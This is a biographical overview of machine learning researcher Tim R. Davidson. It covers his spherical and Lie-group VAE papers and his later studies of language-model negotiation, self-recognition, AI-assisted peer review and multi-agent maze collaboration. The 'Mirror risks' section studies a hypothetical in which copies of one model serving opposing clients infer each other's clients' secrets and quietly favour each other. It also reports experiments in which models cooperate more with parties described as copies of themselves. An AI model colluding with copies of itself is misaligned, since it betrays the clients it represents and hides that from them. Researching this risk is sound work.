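# Tim R. Davidson: from machine learning in Amsterdam to language model research at EPFL

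## Who is Tim R. Davidson, and what did he do before EPFL?

Tim R. Davidson is a machine learning researcher and a doctoral student at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. He studies language models (systems trained on large amounts of text that produce text in reply to text), especially how they interact with one another. Much of this work concerns agents, which are language models set to work on a task over several steps, often by exchanging messages with others. His supervisor is Robert West, who, according to EPFL's *Robert West* page, heads the Data Science & AI Lab. Davidson has also been an intern at Microsoft Research. He is not Tom Davidson, who writes on AI timelines.

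His first papers were about the geometry of models that generate data. An online bibliography entry, *Tim R. Davidson*, lists ten items from 2018 to 2025, or eight distinct works if preprints are counted with their published versions. Four of the eight date from 2018 and 2019, when he was at the University of Amsterdam and then at a small Amsterdam company called Aiconic. The papers list the university as his affiliation but don't show whether he was a student or an employee. A search found no record of his degree.

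### Putting the latent space on a sphere

The first of the four papers is *Hyperspherical Variational Auto-Encoders*, which the other three extend or repair. In it, Davidson, Falorsi and colleagues (2018) proposed a change to a standard generative model. They presented the paper at UAI, a conference on uncertainty in artificial intelligence. All five authors were at Amsterdam. Davidson, Luca Falorsi and Nicola De Cao marked themselves as equal contributors. The other two were Thomas Kipf, who had earlier devised a model for graphs with Max Welling that the paper reuses, and Jakub Tomczak, who wrote with Davidson again in 2019.

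The model in question is the variational autoencoder, or VAE. An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks: an encoder compresses an input, such as the image of a handwritten digit, into a few numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the input from them. The space in which these compressed descriptions lie is the latent space. An ordinary autoencoder is good at rebuilding but poor at generating, since a random point in its latent space will probably lie far from anything that it met in training. The VAE deals with this by having the encoder output a small cloud of probability, the posterior q(z|x), in place of a single point z. Training then maximises

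E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior is from a fixed reference distribution p(z), the prior. If training goes well, the posteriors together cover the prior, and decoding a point drawn from the prior generates new data.

The usual prior is a Gaussian centred on zero. For a Gaussian posterior with mean m, the penalty includes the term ½‖m‖², which grows as m moves away from the origin. When the data form several clusters, this pulls all the cluster centres towards the origin. A uniform prior would avoid this because it favours no location, but it can't be defined on an infinite plane. It can be defined on a sphere, because a sphere's surface is finite.

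Davidson and his co-authors therefore moved the latent space onto a sphere and replaced the Gaussian with the von Mises-Fisher distribution, a bell-shaped distribution on the sphere's surface. In m dimensions its density at a unit vector z is

q(z|μ, κ) = C(κ) exp(κ μᵀz),

where the unit vector μ is the mean direction, the number κ ≥ 0 sets how tightly the distribution concentrates around μ, and C(κ) scales the total probability to one. Since μᵀz is the cosine of the angle between z and μ, the density peaks at μ and falls off equally on all sides. At κ = 0 it is uniform. With a uniform prior, the divergence turns out to depend on κ alone. A posterior pays for being narrow, and it pays the same wherever on the sphere it sits.

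Training such a model took extra mathematics because a VAE learns by passing gradients through a random draw. This is easy for a Gaussian, where the draw can be written as the mean plus scaled noise (the "reparameterization trick"), but the von Mises-Fisher distribution has no such simple formula. The standard sampling method draws the coordinate along the mean direction by proposing values and rejecting some of them, picks a uniformly random direction around that axis, and then reflects the result into place. Davidson and colleagues extended an existing proof for rejection sampling to cover the additional steps, which allowed the network to learn κ. Earlier users of the distribution had held κ constant, which makes the divergence constant too, so it has no effect on training.

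As an example, they drew points from three clusters on a circle, mapped them into 100 dimensions with a noisy, non-linear transformation, and used several models to compress them back into two. The plain autoencoder captured the circle but left most of the latent space empty. The Gaussian VAE collapsed the points around the origin. With the divergence term scaled down, it kept a blurred circle, but its posteriors no longer resembled the prior, so draws from the prior would not decode into anything meaningful. The spherical VAE recovered the circle almost perfectly. They had built the data to suit their model, and they presented the experiment as a check on their intuition.

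The harder test was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with no obvious spherical structure. The table gives the log-likelihood of unseen digits, averaged over ten runs; values closer to zero are better.

| Latent dimensions | Gaussian VAE | Spherical VAE |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −135.73 | −132.50 |
| 5 | −110.21 | −108.43 |
| 10 | −93.84 | −93.16 |
| 20 | −88.90 | −89.02 |
| 40 | −88.93 | −90.87 |

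The spherical model does better than the Gaussian one up to ten dimensions, equally well at twenty and worse at forty. Davidson and his co-authors gave two reasons for the decline. A Gaussian posterior has a separate variance for each dimension, while the von Mises-Fisher has only κ for all of them. The surface area of a unit sphere also shrinks towards zero as dimensions are added, which they already noticed as a problem above twenty. In the table, the spherical model is ahead only where both models do badly, so somebody free to choose the number of dimensions would pick twenty or more and gain nothing in likelihood from the sphere.

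The case for the sphere is stronger when the goal is a useful latent space. With 100 labelled digits and a nearest-neighbour classifier on five latent dimensions, the spherical model reached 87.5% accuracy and the Gaussian one 81.8%. Davidson and his colleagues also put the sphere into Kipf's graph model to predict missing citations between papers. The area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of ranking quality, rose from 92.7 to 94.1 on the Cora dataset and from 90.3 to 94.7 on Citeseer, but fell from 97.1 to 96.0 on Pubmed, the largest of the three. They suspected that the Gaussian's extra variance parameters helped on Pubmed, and that some graphs do not suit a sphere.

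Later researchers have drawn different conclusions from how these models behave in high dimensions, where a Gaussian puts nearly all its mass on a thin spherical shell. *Disentanglement with Hyperspherical Latent Spaces using Diffusion Variational Autoencoders* (2020) cites the 2018 paper on the similarity between the two kinds of VAE, and gives that as a reason to use a high-dimensional sphere. In *Improving the Generation of VAEs with High Dimensional Latent Spaces*, Ascarate, Lebrat and colleagues (2025) started from the same shell but compressed the latent vectors towards an "island" on the sphere, because vectors spread over the whole surface are too sparse to generate from.

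### From spheres to rotations

If the latent space should match the shape of the data, some data need a shape other than a sphere. Pictures of an object from every angle vary with its orientation, so the matching space is SO(3), the set of all three-dimensional rotations. A full turn about an axis traces a loop in SO(3) that cannot be continuously shrunk to a point, whereas every loop in flat space can. No continuous, invertible map can therefore carry SO(3) into flat space of the same dimension. An encoder that gives each rotation its own point in that flat space must place some nearly identical poses far apart.

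Falorsi, Pim de Haan and Davidson contributed equally to the workshop paper *Explorations in Homeomorphic Variational Auto-Encoding* (2018), written with De Cao, Maurice Weiler, Patrick Forré and Taco Cohen. The team built a VAE whose latent variable is a rotation. Their method draws a three-dimensional vector near zero and converts it to a rotation, with the vector's direction as the axis and its length as the angle. It then multiplies the result by a mean rotation from the encoder. Because adding a full turn to the angle gives the same rotation, computing the density at a rotation requires summing over all the vectors that lead to it and correcting each for how the mapping stretches space.

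How the encoder represents its mean rotation also matters. Davidson and his coauthors compared four options and predicted from topology that only one, which passes through a pair of points on two spheres, could be continuous. In a test on artificial data, it was the only model without jumps in the latent space. Its reconstruction error in a plain autoencoder was 0.01, compared with at least 0.27 for the others.

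They then trained on a million images of a rotating coloured cube. The best rotation model reached a negative log-likelihood of 46.9 (lower is better), against 140.7 for a Gaussian VAE with three dimensions and 55.7 for one with thirty. But the rotation model also had a special decoder that rotates an internal description of the object. With an ordinary decoder, like the one in the Gaussian models, it scored 123.6, well behind a ten-dimensional Gaussian at 64.0. The likelihoods alone are therefore weak evidence about the latent space. Images decoded along smooth paths are better evidence, and they showed that the ten-dimensional Gaussian model had learned disconnected patches, while the rotation model had learned a nearly perfect encoding. Falorsi and colleagues acknowledged another limitation, that the user must know the shape of the data in advance.

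The next paper made the method general. Falorsi, de Haan and colleagues (2019), in *Reparameterizing Distributions on Lie Groups*, extended it to Lie groups, which are families of symmetries that one can traverse continuously, such as rotations and translations. Davidson and Forré were the remaining authors, and the paper appeared at AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics. Every Lie group has a companion flat space, its Lie algebra, and a function called the exponential map that leads from the flat space to the group. One samples in the flat space from any convenient density r, applies the map, and multiplies by a group element to move the result where one wants it. The main theorem gives the density at a group element a before that last move:

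p(a) = Σ r(x) |J(x)|⁻¹, summed over all x with exp(x) = a,

where J(x) measures how much the map stretches or squeezes volume at x. The circle is the simplest case. One winds a line around it, and the density at an angle α is r(α) plus the values of r at every point a whole number of turns away. Nothing stretches, so J is 1. The authors worked out the formulas for products of circles, for SO(3), and for rotations combined with translations, which describe the movement of rigid bodies in robotics.

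Their experiments show why this is useful. If an object looks the same after a third of a turn, an estimate of its pose should have three peaks, which a single bell curve cannot represent. The researchers combined their method with a normalizing flow, a neural network that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one, and the model learned the separate peaks. They used synthetic objects (a randomly generated vector with the symmetry imposed on it and, in another test, just two points) and judged the results from plots. They called the experiments prototypes and acknowledged that specialised solutions might exist for particular groups. The paper contributes a general method, which people still build on. *Reparameterization through Coverings and Topological Weight Priors* (2026) names reparameterization on Lie groups as its inspiration and replaces the exponential map with a broader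 class of maps.

### One concentration number for each sphere

The 2018 paper did not solve the sphere's weakness in high dimensions. In *Increasing Expressivity of a Hyperspherical VAE*, Davidson, Tomczak and Gavves (2019) attributed this weakness to κ, a single number that sets the concentration for every dimension at once. The model therefore cannot represent one feature with high certainty and another with low certainty. They called this limitation the "hyperspherical bottleneck".

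To fix this, they split the large sphere into several small ones, each with its own mean direction and its own κ. If the parts are independent, the total divergence is the sum of their divergences. A 40-dimensional sphere sits in a space of 41 coordinates. Splitting those coordinates among one 10-dimensional and three 9-dimensional spheres gives four concentration parameters instead of one, but reduces the degrees of freedom from 40 to 37. A Gaussian would gain nothing from this split, because it already has a variance for each dimension.

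On three image datasets, the products beat the best single sphere. Log-likelihood, averaged over three runs, improved from −96.32 to −92.25 on a fixed version of MNIST, from −143.49 to −139.30 on Caltech 101 Silhouettes, and from −113.83 to −112.58 on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters. More spheres did not always help, and breaking the space down entirely into circles made training too unstable to finish on most datasets.

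Uneven splits also hurt performance. When Davidson and his co-authors combined one 34-dimensional sphere with three circles, the MNIST score dropped to −108.42, far below that of a single sphere. They found that in very unbalanced splits, the network encodes all its information in the circles and leaves the large sphere unused. They attributed this to the divergence, whose size depends strongly on dimension as well as on κ, so if the small spheres can carry enough information for the decoder, the loss is lowest when the large sphere's κ is zero. They left open whether a model could learn a good split for itself. Their main comparison was with single spheres, so it does not show whether a product of spheres outperforms a Gaussian VAE in high dimensions.

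### Aiconic, and the years without publications

Davidson's affiliations on these papers show his move out of the university. In 2018 he listed only Amsterdam. On the Lie groups paper, he and Falorsi listed both Amsterdam and Aiconic. On the 2019 paper with Tomczak and Efstratios Gavves, who were both at Amsterdam, he listed only Aiconic.

Aiconic was a machine learning company that worked with transaction data. Its profile on Wellfound, a start-up jobs site, gives its size as one to ten employees and lists Davidson and Falorsi under "ML research". Its profile on Magnet.me, a Dutch careers site, places the company in Amsterdam with a staff of five and describes a team that built data pipelines and prediction systems for clients and published at machine learning conferences. That profile includes New York University, UC Berkeley and the University of Amsterdam among the team's universities,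 but does not show who attended which, so where Davidson took his degree remains unclear. Neither profile is dated.

The bibliography has nothing between the 2019 papers and his first EPFL work, a 2024 study of language models that negotiate. The entry lists the Amsterdam and EPFL papers under one author with one ORCID, an identifier that distinguishes researchers with the same name. Searches found no personal home page and no profile on OpenReview, a peer-review platform where many machine learning researchers list their past positions. It is therefore unknown how long he stayed at Aiconic or what he did between Aiconic and EPFL.

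## What has he studied as a doctoral student at EPFL?

EPFL listed Davidson among Robert West's current doctoral students in August and September 2026. The listing gives no start date or thesis title, and no record shows a later post.

West's laboratory, dlab, works on artificial intelligence, natural language processing and computational social science, which uses large datasets to study social behaviour. According to EPFL, West focuses on building AI that is safe for humanity.

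West and Veniamin Veselovsky are co-authors on all three papers below, and Giuseppe Russo Latona on two. Manoel Horta Ribeiro co-wrote one and is thanked in the other two. In 2024 Davidson acknowledged a grant from Cohere For AI, the research arm of the model developer Cohere. He tested Cohere's models in both papers he led, and they did not do especially well in either.

### Negotiation as a test of agents

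Davidson's negotiation paper, *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the large machine learning conferences. It gave several reasons for replacing static tests, in which every model answers the same fixed questions. Developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model was trained on a published test. If the test is kept secret instead, others cannot check it. Static tests also become too easy as models improve, and they reveal little about long exchanges or how models from different companies interact.

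In a negotiation game the opponent is also a model, so the test gets harder as models get better. Two agents receive a setting, such as a landlord and a tenant discussing a lease, and one or more issues to settle. Each agent also has a private table of payoffs for every possible outcome. The agents take turns writing a private note and then a message to the other side. The game ends when both use a set phrase to signal agreement, or after ten rounds.

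An agent's score is the sum of its payoffs on all issues, weighted by how much each issue matters to it and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the two sides fail to agree on even one issue, both score zero. Davidson and his co-authors illustrated the types of issue with two people sharing a pizza. If Alice and Bob are both hungry, each slice she takes leaves one fewer for him. If both like cheese, they want the same thing and only have to discover that. With two issues, they may be able to trade. Alice, who is hungrier, could take more slices and let Bob have the thick crust he loves.

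The researchers also used the private notes to check consistency. Each agent had to write down which offers it would accept, and an offer worse than its own stated limit counted as unfaithful. Every model played both sides and both starting positions to cancel out any advantage from the role or from speaking first.

Their three headline findings were:

- Only closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, could complete the tasks. Meta's open LLaMA 2 models failed a qualifying round that required one agreement in ten games.
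- The models found cooperation hardest. When they played against copies of themselves in two-issue games with opposed interests but room for trades, their deals paid between 0.45 and 0.56 on average. Splitting everything evenly, with no trade at all, would have paid 0.5.
- The strongest models sometimes lost to weaker ones. GPT-4 followed instructions perfectly when playing against itself but reached agreement in only 28% of those games, compared with 46% for the older GPT-3.5.

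The table shows how those two models did in games against other companies' models and each other.

| Type of game | GPT-3.5, all games | GPT-4, all games | GPT-3.5, deals only | GPT-4, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One issue, opposed interests | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| One issue, shared interests | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Two issues, no room for cooperation | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
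| Two issues, room for cooperation | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Davidson and colleagues called GPT-3.5 the strongest negotiator overall, but the evidence is fairly thin. The standard errors on the "all games" figures run from 0.02 to 0.05, so none of the gaps between models is conclusive, and GPT-4's high price limited it to about 15 runs per setting. The only clear difference is that GPT-3.5 got much better terms in deals on a single contested issue. GPT-4's low agreement rate also depends on the ten-round limit. Its games against itself lasted 9.6 rounds on average, so most reached the limit, and it is unclear how many would have ended in a deal with more time.

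The first finding is now the most dated, as Davidson and his co-authors expected. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) ran negotiations over a car purchase with ten separate terms, using the open models Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1. The agents still had trouble cooperating. Davidson and his co-authors had pointed out that to trade across issues, an agent must infer what the other side wants. The 2026 experiment removed most of that difficulty by giving some agents a ranked summary of the other side's priorities. The agents took in this information early and accurately, but it helped them little. When only the seller had the summary, the seller's payoff fell and the buyer's rose. When both sides had one, their combined payoff rose only from 1.096 to 1.148, where 2 would mean that each got its ideal contract.

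The final agreements in that experiment depended much more on the first price mentioned than on what the agents valued. This supports the decision in the 2024 paper to have each model play both starting positions. Cosentino and colleagues also had agents state, before each offer, what they would give and what they wanted in return, but the deals became no more efficient. Inferring the other side's preferences therefore seems not to have been the main obstacle, at least for these two models.

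A much larger experiment suggests that a model's instructions strongly affect how it negotiates. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited 253 people to write prompts for negotiating agents and ran about 120,000 negotiations between them. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, so they differed only in their prompts. Agents with warm, friendly instructions reached more deals and earned more overall in games with room for trades. However, they took a smaller share of the deals they reached, while dominant agents took a larger share. The 2024 table shows a similar split between agreement rate and deal quality, but here prompts produced it within a single model. Davidson and colleagues had acknowledged that each model probably had a better prompt than the shared one they used, so their ranking shows how the models compare under one set of instructions.

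Other researchers have since used negotiation to train models as well as test them. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) introduced a benchmark with nine settings, including deception and monopoly, and used human preference data to improve models' bargaining.

### Can a model pick out its own answers?

A model negotiating against a copy of itself might notice this if it can tell its own output from that of other models. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can do so in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, published in the Findings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Because outsiders cannot inspect the inner workings of most leading models, the team wanted a test that needs only the text they produce. They borrowed the idea of the security question, which a bank might use to check a customer's identity.

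In the test, each model first wrote 500 questions meant to help it tell its own answers from other models'. All the models then answered a sample of these questions without being told what the questions were for. Finally, the researchers gave each model a question with two, three or five answers and asked it to choose the one it had written. They removed answers that revealed a model's name, and they repeated the test with answers limited to 100 and 250 words.

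The ten models were Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Command R+, Mixtral 8x22B, and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Each gave more than 45,000 verdicts.

To compare choices among two, three and five answers, the team assumed that a model gives every answer a noisy score and picks the highest. Scores for other models' answers come from a bell curve centred on 0, and the score for its own answer comes from one centred on an unknown number X. With two answers, the chance of picking its own is then

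P(own) = Φ(X/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If X is 0, the model is guessing. A model that finds its own answer among five 20% of the time therefore gets the same rating as one that finds it among two 50% of the time.

Several models scored above chance on average, but comparing pairs of models doesn't support self-recognition. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time, so both models usually picked Opus's answer. Both figures would be above 50% if both models recognised themselves, and near 50% if neither could tell the answers apart.

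Across the panel, weaker models tended to pick stronger models' answers and stronger models tended to pick their own, in an order that resembled public rankings of ability, with GPT-4 as the main exception. The team then asked the models which answer they preferred, without mentioning authorship, and the overall pattern stayed the same. This is the strongest evidence for the team's interpretation that the models were choosing the answer they rated best, regardless of which model wrote it. The team suggested preference training, in which a model learns to favour the outputs that human raters like, as a possible cause. If different companies' raters like similar things, the companies' models will end up with similar preferences. The team had no objective measure of answer quality and called this explanation a conjecture.

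Some models did pick their own answers more than 90% of the time on particular questions, usually because of a telltale habit. Llama 3 70B often complimented the user, and Opus often began by noting that it was an AI. In the 100-word test, Opus picked its own answers 82% of the time when they opened this way and 62% when they did not. The team thought that a model could probably recognise itself with a series of well-chosen questions. But the models did no better on questions they had written themselves, and no question worked well for more than half of the models.

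The experiment also showed position bias, a model's tendency to choose an answer because of its place in the list. Opus favoured the last answer and Llama 3 8B the first. Gemini 1.0 Pro had no preference between two answers but leaned strongly towards the end of a list of three or five. Longer answers made the bias stronger in these models. One existing remedy is to estimate a model's bias once and subtract it, but this cannot work if the bias changes with the number and length of the answers. Davidson and colleagues reduced the problem by showing the answers in many orders, and they warned that position bias could distort comparisons on any multiple-choice benchmark.

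Studies of the same question have had mixed results. At about the same time, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported that some models could recognise their own summaries and tended to favour them. Davidson's team suggested that the summarisation task, the smaller set of models or the short, structured outputs in that study might explain why its results differed from theirs. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) also reports that the chat version of Llama 3 8B, which was only slightly above chance in Davidson's test, recognised its own text in several tasks, while the version without chat training did poorly.

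Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) took up this disagreement in *Know Thyself?*, testing ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. When asked which of the ten had written a text, the models were right between 10% and 11% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. For 500-word texts, 97.7% of their answers named the GPT or Claude families, which had written only 40% of the texts. The models' written reasoning often linked good writing to these families. That fits the "best answer" reading quite well, although these models were naming a prestigious author, while those tested in 2024 were claiming the text as their own.

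Other experiments suggest that a model may respond differently to its own text even if it can't identify that text in a quiz. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that after chat training, models make more confident predictions when the preceding text is their own output. The models could also report when someone else had written the start of their reply. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that models do this by comparing the text with their earlier internal activity. Davidson's test used only the models' final choices, so it could not have detected such signals. His 2024 result therefore still looks sound for models that have to name the author of a finished text, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of recognition.

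### Mirror risks

Davidson and colleagues cared about self-recognition partly because of what they called "mirror risks". Training a leading model is so expensive that many services will rely on the same few, and two parties to a dispute could easily end up with copies of one model. Human lawyers have to keep clients' secrets and may not represent both sides. Davidson and colleagues imagined two copies of the same lawyer on opposite sides of a case, differing only in what their clients have told them. If one copy realises it is facing itself, it can predict the other's next moves by asking what it would do. It can also infer the other client's secrets from what the other copy has said. The copies might also start to favour each other without telling their clients.

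This creates a problem for watermarks, which are hidden patterns that identify AI-written text. They help people audit the use of AI, but they could let one model detect another.

The argument requires a model first to find out that it faces a copy of itself and then to behave differently. Davidson's experiment tested only an ability relevant to the first step. Later work has concentrated on the second by telling the models who their opponents are. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four models play a public goods game, in which each player decides how much to contribute to a shared pot. Telling the models that they were playing against themselves significantly increased cooperation in some settings and decreased it in others.

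*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) examined the reasons with two recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3. Sol's choices depended on how closely related to Sol the prompt made the other party, for example by calling it a continuation of Sol or a fork. The researchers concluded that Sol's cooperation with copies did not come from predicting their behaviour, and that Sol seemed to care more about parties described as close to itself. In the lawyer example's terms, this is evidence for favouritism and, in this one setting, against strategic simulation.

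A false label might change behaviour too. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that models asked which family they belonged to named the right one in 35% of answers when they had no label. When given a false label, they repeated it in 78% of answers and named their true family in 11%. So the first step of the argument may not require self-recognition, since an agent could learn who it is dealing with, or be misled about it, from its instructions or the other side's messages. The lawyer example is still hypothetical, because these experiments used games and artificial choices, and none shows a model extracting a client's secrets from a copy.

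### AI-assisted peer review

Davidson's third EPFL paper from 2024, which he co-authored with Russo Latona as first author, was about the use of AI in peer review in his own field. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) examined how many reviews at ICLR 2024 had been written with AI and whether this affected which papers were accepted. ICLR suited the question because it publishes all reviews and scores, including those of rejected papers. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in the *Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction* in 2025.

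The team ran all 28,028 reviews of the 7,404 submissions through GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, which flagged 4,887. The detector had wrongly flagged about 1.7% of reviews written before ChatGPT. After subtracting that rate, the team estimated that at least 15.8% of the 2024 reviews were AI-assisted. On a scale from 1 to 10, the flagged reviews gave scores 0.14 points higher on average than human reviews of the same paper.

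To estimate the effect on acceptance, they matched pairs of papers. One paper in each pair had exactly one AI-assisted review. The other had the same number of reviews, all by humans, and the same scores on all but one. For example, a paper with human scores of 6 and 5 and an AI-assisted 8 could be matched with a paper that had human scores of 6, 5 and 7. They let the remaining score differ because a higher score was one way AI assistance might help a paper. If several papers could be matched, they chose the one whose abstract and reviews were most similar in content.

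Papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. For borderline papers, whose shared human scores averaged between 5 and 6, the difference was 4.9 points over a baseline acceptance rate of 73.6%.

The main weakness is the detector. Subtracting the error rate corrects the overall share, but it cannot show which reviews were wrongly flagged, and the matched comparison depends on those individual labels. At an error rate of 1.7%, the flagged group would include about 400 reviews written without AI, and the human group would include an unknown number of AI-assisted ones. Random mistakes would make the two groups more alike and the effect look smaller. If GPTZero tends to flag a polished, polite style, and polite reviewers give higher scores, the effect would look larger than it is. Russo Latona and colleagues got similar effects with stricter thresholds,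 which addresses borderline labels but not a consistent bias. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites a test of 18 detectors on 788,984 AI-written reviews as evidence that detectors are unreliable for single reviews.

*Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) also found higher scores, using reviews known to come from AI. Compared with human reviews of the same papers that made the same overall recommendation, these reviews gave higher marks for soundness, presentation and contribution.

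Even with a perfect detector, the higher scores might not be due to AI, because nobody assigned it to reviewers at random. Matching made the papers similar, but the reviewers who used AI may have been busier, less expert or more lenient, and might have given higher scores without it. The team also couldn't tell whether a reviewer had used AI to correct the English or to write the whole review.

A later experiment at ICLR 2025 did use random assignment, but it tested a milder form of assistance, AI feedback on reviews that reviewers had written. *AI for Auto-Research* reports that it covered 22,467 reviews, that reviewers revised their reviews about a quarter of the time, and that acceptance rates did not change. Reviews written entirely by AI appear to have become common. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an estimate by the detection company Pangram Labs that they made up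 about 21% of reviews at ICLR 2026, but this figure has not been peer reviewed and again depends on a detector.

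## What did his work with Microsoft Research find about AI agents working together?

Davidson continued to study how models interact during an internship at Microsoft Research. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models that can solve a maze alone can also solve it with a partner. Most did significantly worse with a partner, even when it was a copy of the same model, and the team called this drop the collaboration gap. The preprint came out in November 2025, and a revised version appeared at COLM 2026, a conference on language models, as *The Collaboration Gap: Exploration and Benchmarking of Open-World Agentic Cooperation* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026). Neither version gives the dates of the internship.

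His co-authors were Adam Fourney, Saleema Amershi, Eric Horvitz and Ece Kamar at Microsoft, and Robert West at EPFL. Fourney had been the first author of a 2024 paper on Magentic-One, a system of several cooperating agents, and in 2009 Kamar had published on helpful behaviour in collaborative planning. The team cited Davidson's negotiation study as a forerunner, but noted that negotiators often have reasons to withhold information or deceive. To isolate collaboration, the team chose mazes, which psychologists had used since the 1980s to study how two people come to describe things in the same way.

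### A maze with half the map missing

The test starts with a random maze of 6×6 cells. About 30% of the cells are walls, and the route from start to goal takes seven to nine steps on average. A program makes two copies and hides about half the cells in each, so that together they show the whole maze. Each agent gets the rules and one copy, drawn in text symbols. The agents may move one cell at a time, a move counts only after both agree to it, and stepping into a wall ends the game. The researchers prescribed no format except a phrase to call out at the goal, so the agents must work out how to describe cells and who proposes the moves. The dialogue ends with that phrase or after 50 turns.

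A third model, GPT-4.1, then reads the transcript and extracts the moves on which the agents agreed. Since agents may count rows from the top or the bottom, and from zero or one, a program tries many such conventions and keeps the most favourable reading. The score is

(a − b)/a,

where a is the length of the shortest route from start to goal and b is the distance still left from the last valid position. If a is 8 and the pair stops two steps short, the score is (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. A pair that ends up farther from the goal than it began gets a negative score.

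The team first tested each model alone, giving it the full map and then both half-maps at once. With the full map, about half of the 32 models solved nearly every maze. About a third did significantly worse when they had to combine two half-maps. Finally, each model got one half-map and a copy of itself got the other, and almost all the models did worse than they had alone. The table shows the results for ten of the models working with their own copies.

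| Model | Mean score | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.86 | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Grok-3 | 0.41 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.39 | 1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.38 | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.36 | 4% |

The mean score includes partial progress, which makes the weak pairs look better than they were. Two copies of GPT-4.1-mini, a model that can solve these mazes on its own, reached the goal in 1% of their games.

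Davidson and his co-authors drew attention to distilled models, which developers train to reproduce the behaviour of a larger model at lower cost. GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite are both distilled, and both did much worse than their larger counterparts. Grok-3-mini, which its developer reportedly built for its size without distillation, did much better than the larger Grok-3. The team suggested that distillation may lose more than rare knowledge. But they also list GPT-5-mini as distilled, and it scored 0.86, so distillation can't fully explain the results. The worst performers are also among the smallest models, and the comparison does not separate the effect of size from that of distillation.

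### How two copies of Grok-3 agreed to walk into a wall

Before two agents can plan a route, they must make sure they mean the same thing by the same words. Psychologists call this grounding, and a dialogue between two copies of Grok-3 shows how it can fail. The first agent gave coordinates as (row, column) without saying so, and suggested moving right from the start at (1,1) to (1,2). The second agent used (column, row). The start and the goal, (1,1) and (5,5), could not reveal the difference because they read the same both ways.

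The second agent's map showed a wall directly below the start, but the agent reported it as a wall at (1,2). It therefore rejected the move to the right and proposed moving down to (2,1). The first agent accepted that (1,2) was a wall, although its own map showed a path there. It had also described the cell below the start as open, when its map hid that cell. It called the move down safe, so the two agreed to move into the wall.

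Stronger models tended to prevent such mix-ups at the beginning. In one example, o3 opened by listing every cell of its half-map with coordinates, stated that row 0, column 0 was the top left, and asked for the cells it could not see. GPT-4.1-mini opened by explaining its symbols and describing the two cells next to the start.

The 2026 version adds a statistical test of this link. Language models annotated 50 dialogues from each of 53 pairings. The team used the annotations to compute a grounding score between 0 and 1, which rises when the agents agree on the start and goal, share their maps and merge them early. Across the pairings, this score correlated with the maze score at 0.69. Pairs that planned more than three moves ahead averaged 0.75 in the maze, and pairs that explored step by step averaged 0.47. Planning ahead brought no measurable benefit without grounding, which makes sense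 because an agent that has seen only half the maze can only guess at a full route. Davidson and colleagues warned against reading these results as proof of cause. A more capable model may be better at both grounding and navigation, and their control for capability relied partly on their own sorting of models into three broad tiers.

About half of the annotated dialogues contained a disagreement. Copies of the same model disagreed less often, with odds about 40% lower than for other pairs, but agreement did not always mean the agents were right. In one game, Gemini 2.5 Flash misread its own map and wrongly corrected GPT-4.1, which accepted the error. By contrast, when Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly reported a wall to Grok-3-mini, Grok-3-mini pointed out that the map Gemini had shared earlier showed a path there, and Gemini withdrew the objection.

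### The first message and relay inference

The team also paired different models with each other. A strong partner usually helped a weak model, but the pair rarely did as well as two copies of the strong model. The result often depended on which model went first.

| Stronger and weaker model | Stronger one starts | Weaker one starts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini and GPT-4.1-mini | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano | 0.65 | 0.45 |
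| o3 and GPT-4.1-mini | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| o3 and GPT-4.1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The margins of error range from 0.03 to 0.11, so the first three differences are probably real and the others may be chance. One likely reason for the effect is that the models imitate each other. When GPT-4.1-mini opened with a bare suggestion to move right, o3 also went step by step instead of laying out the whole map as it usually did. GPT-4.1-mini, in turn, adopted the coordinates that o3 had introduced.

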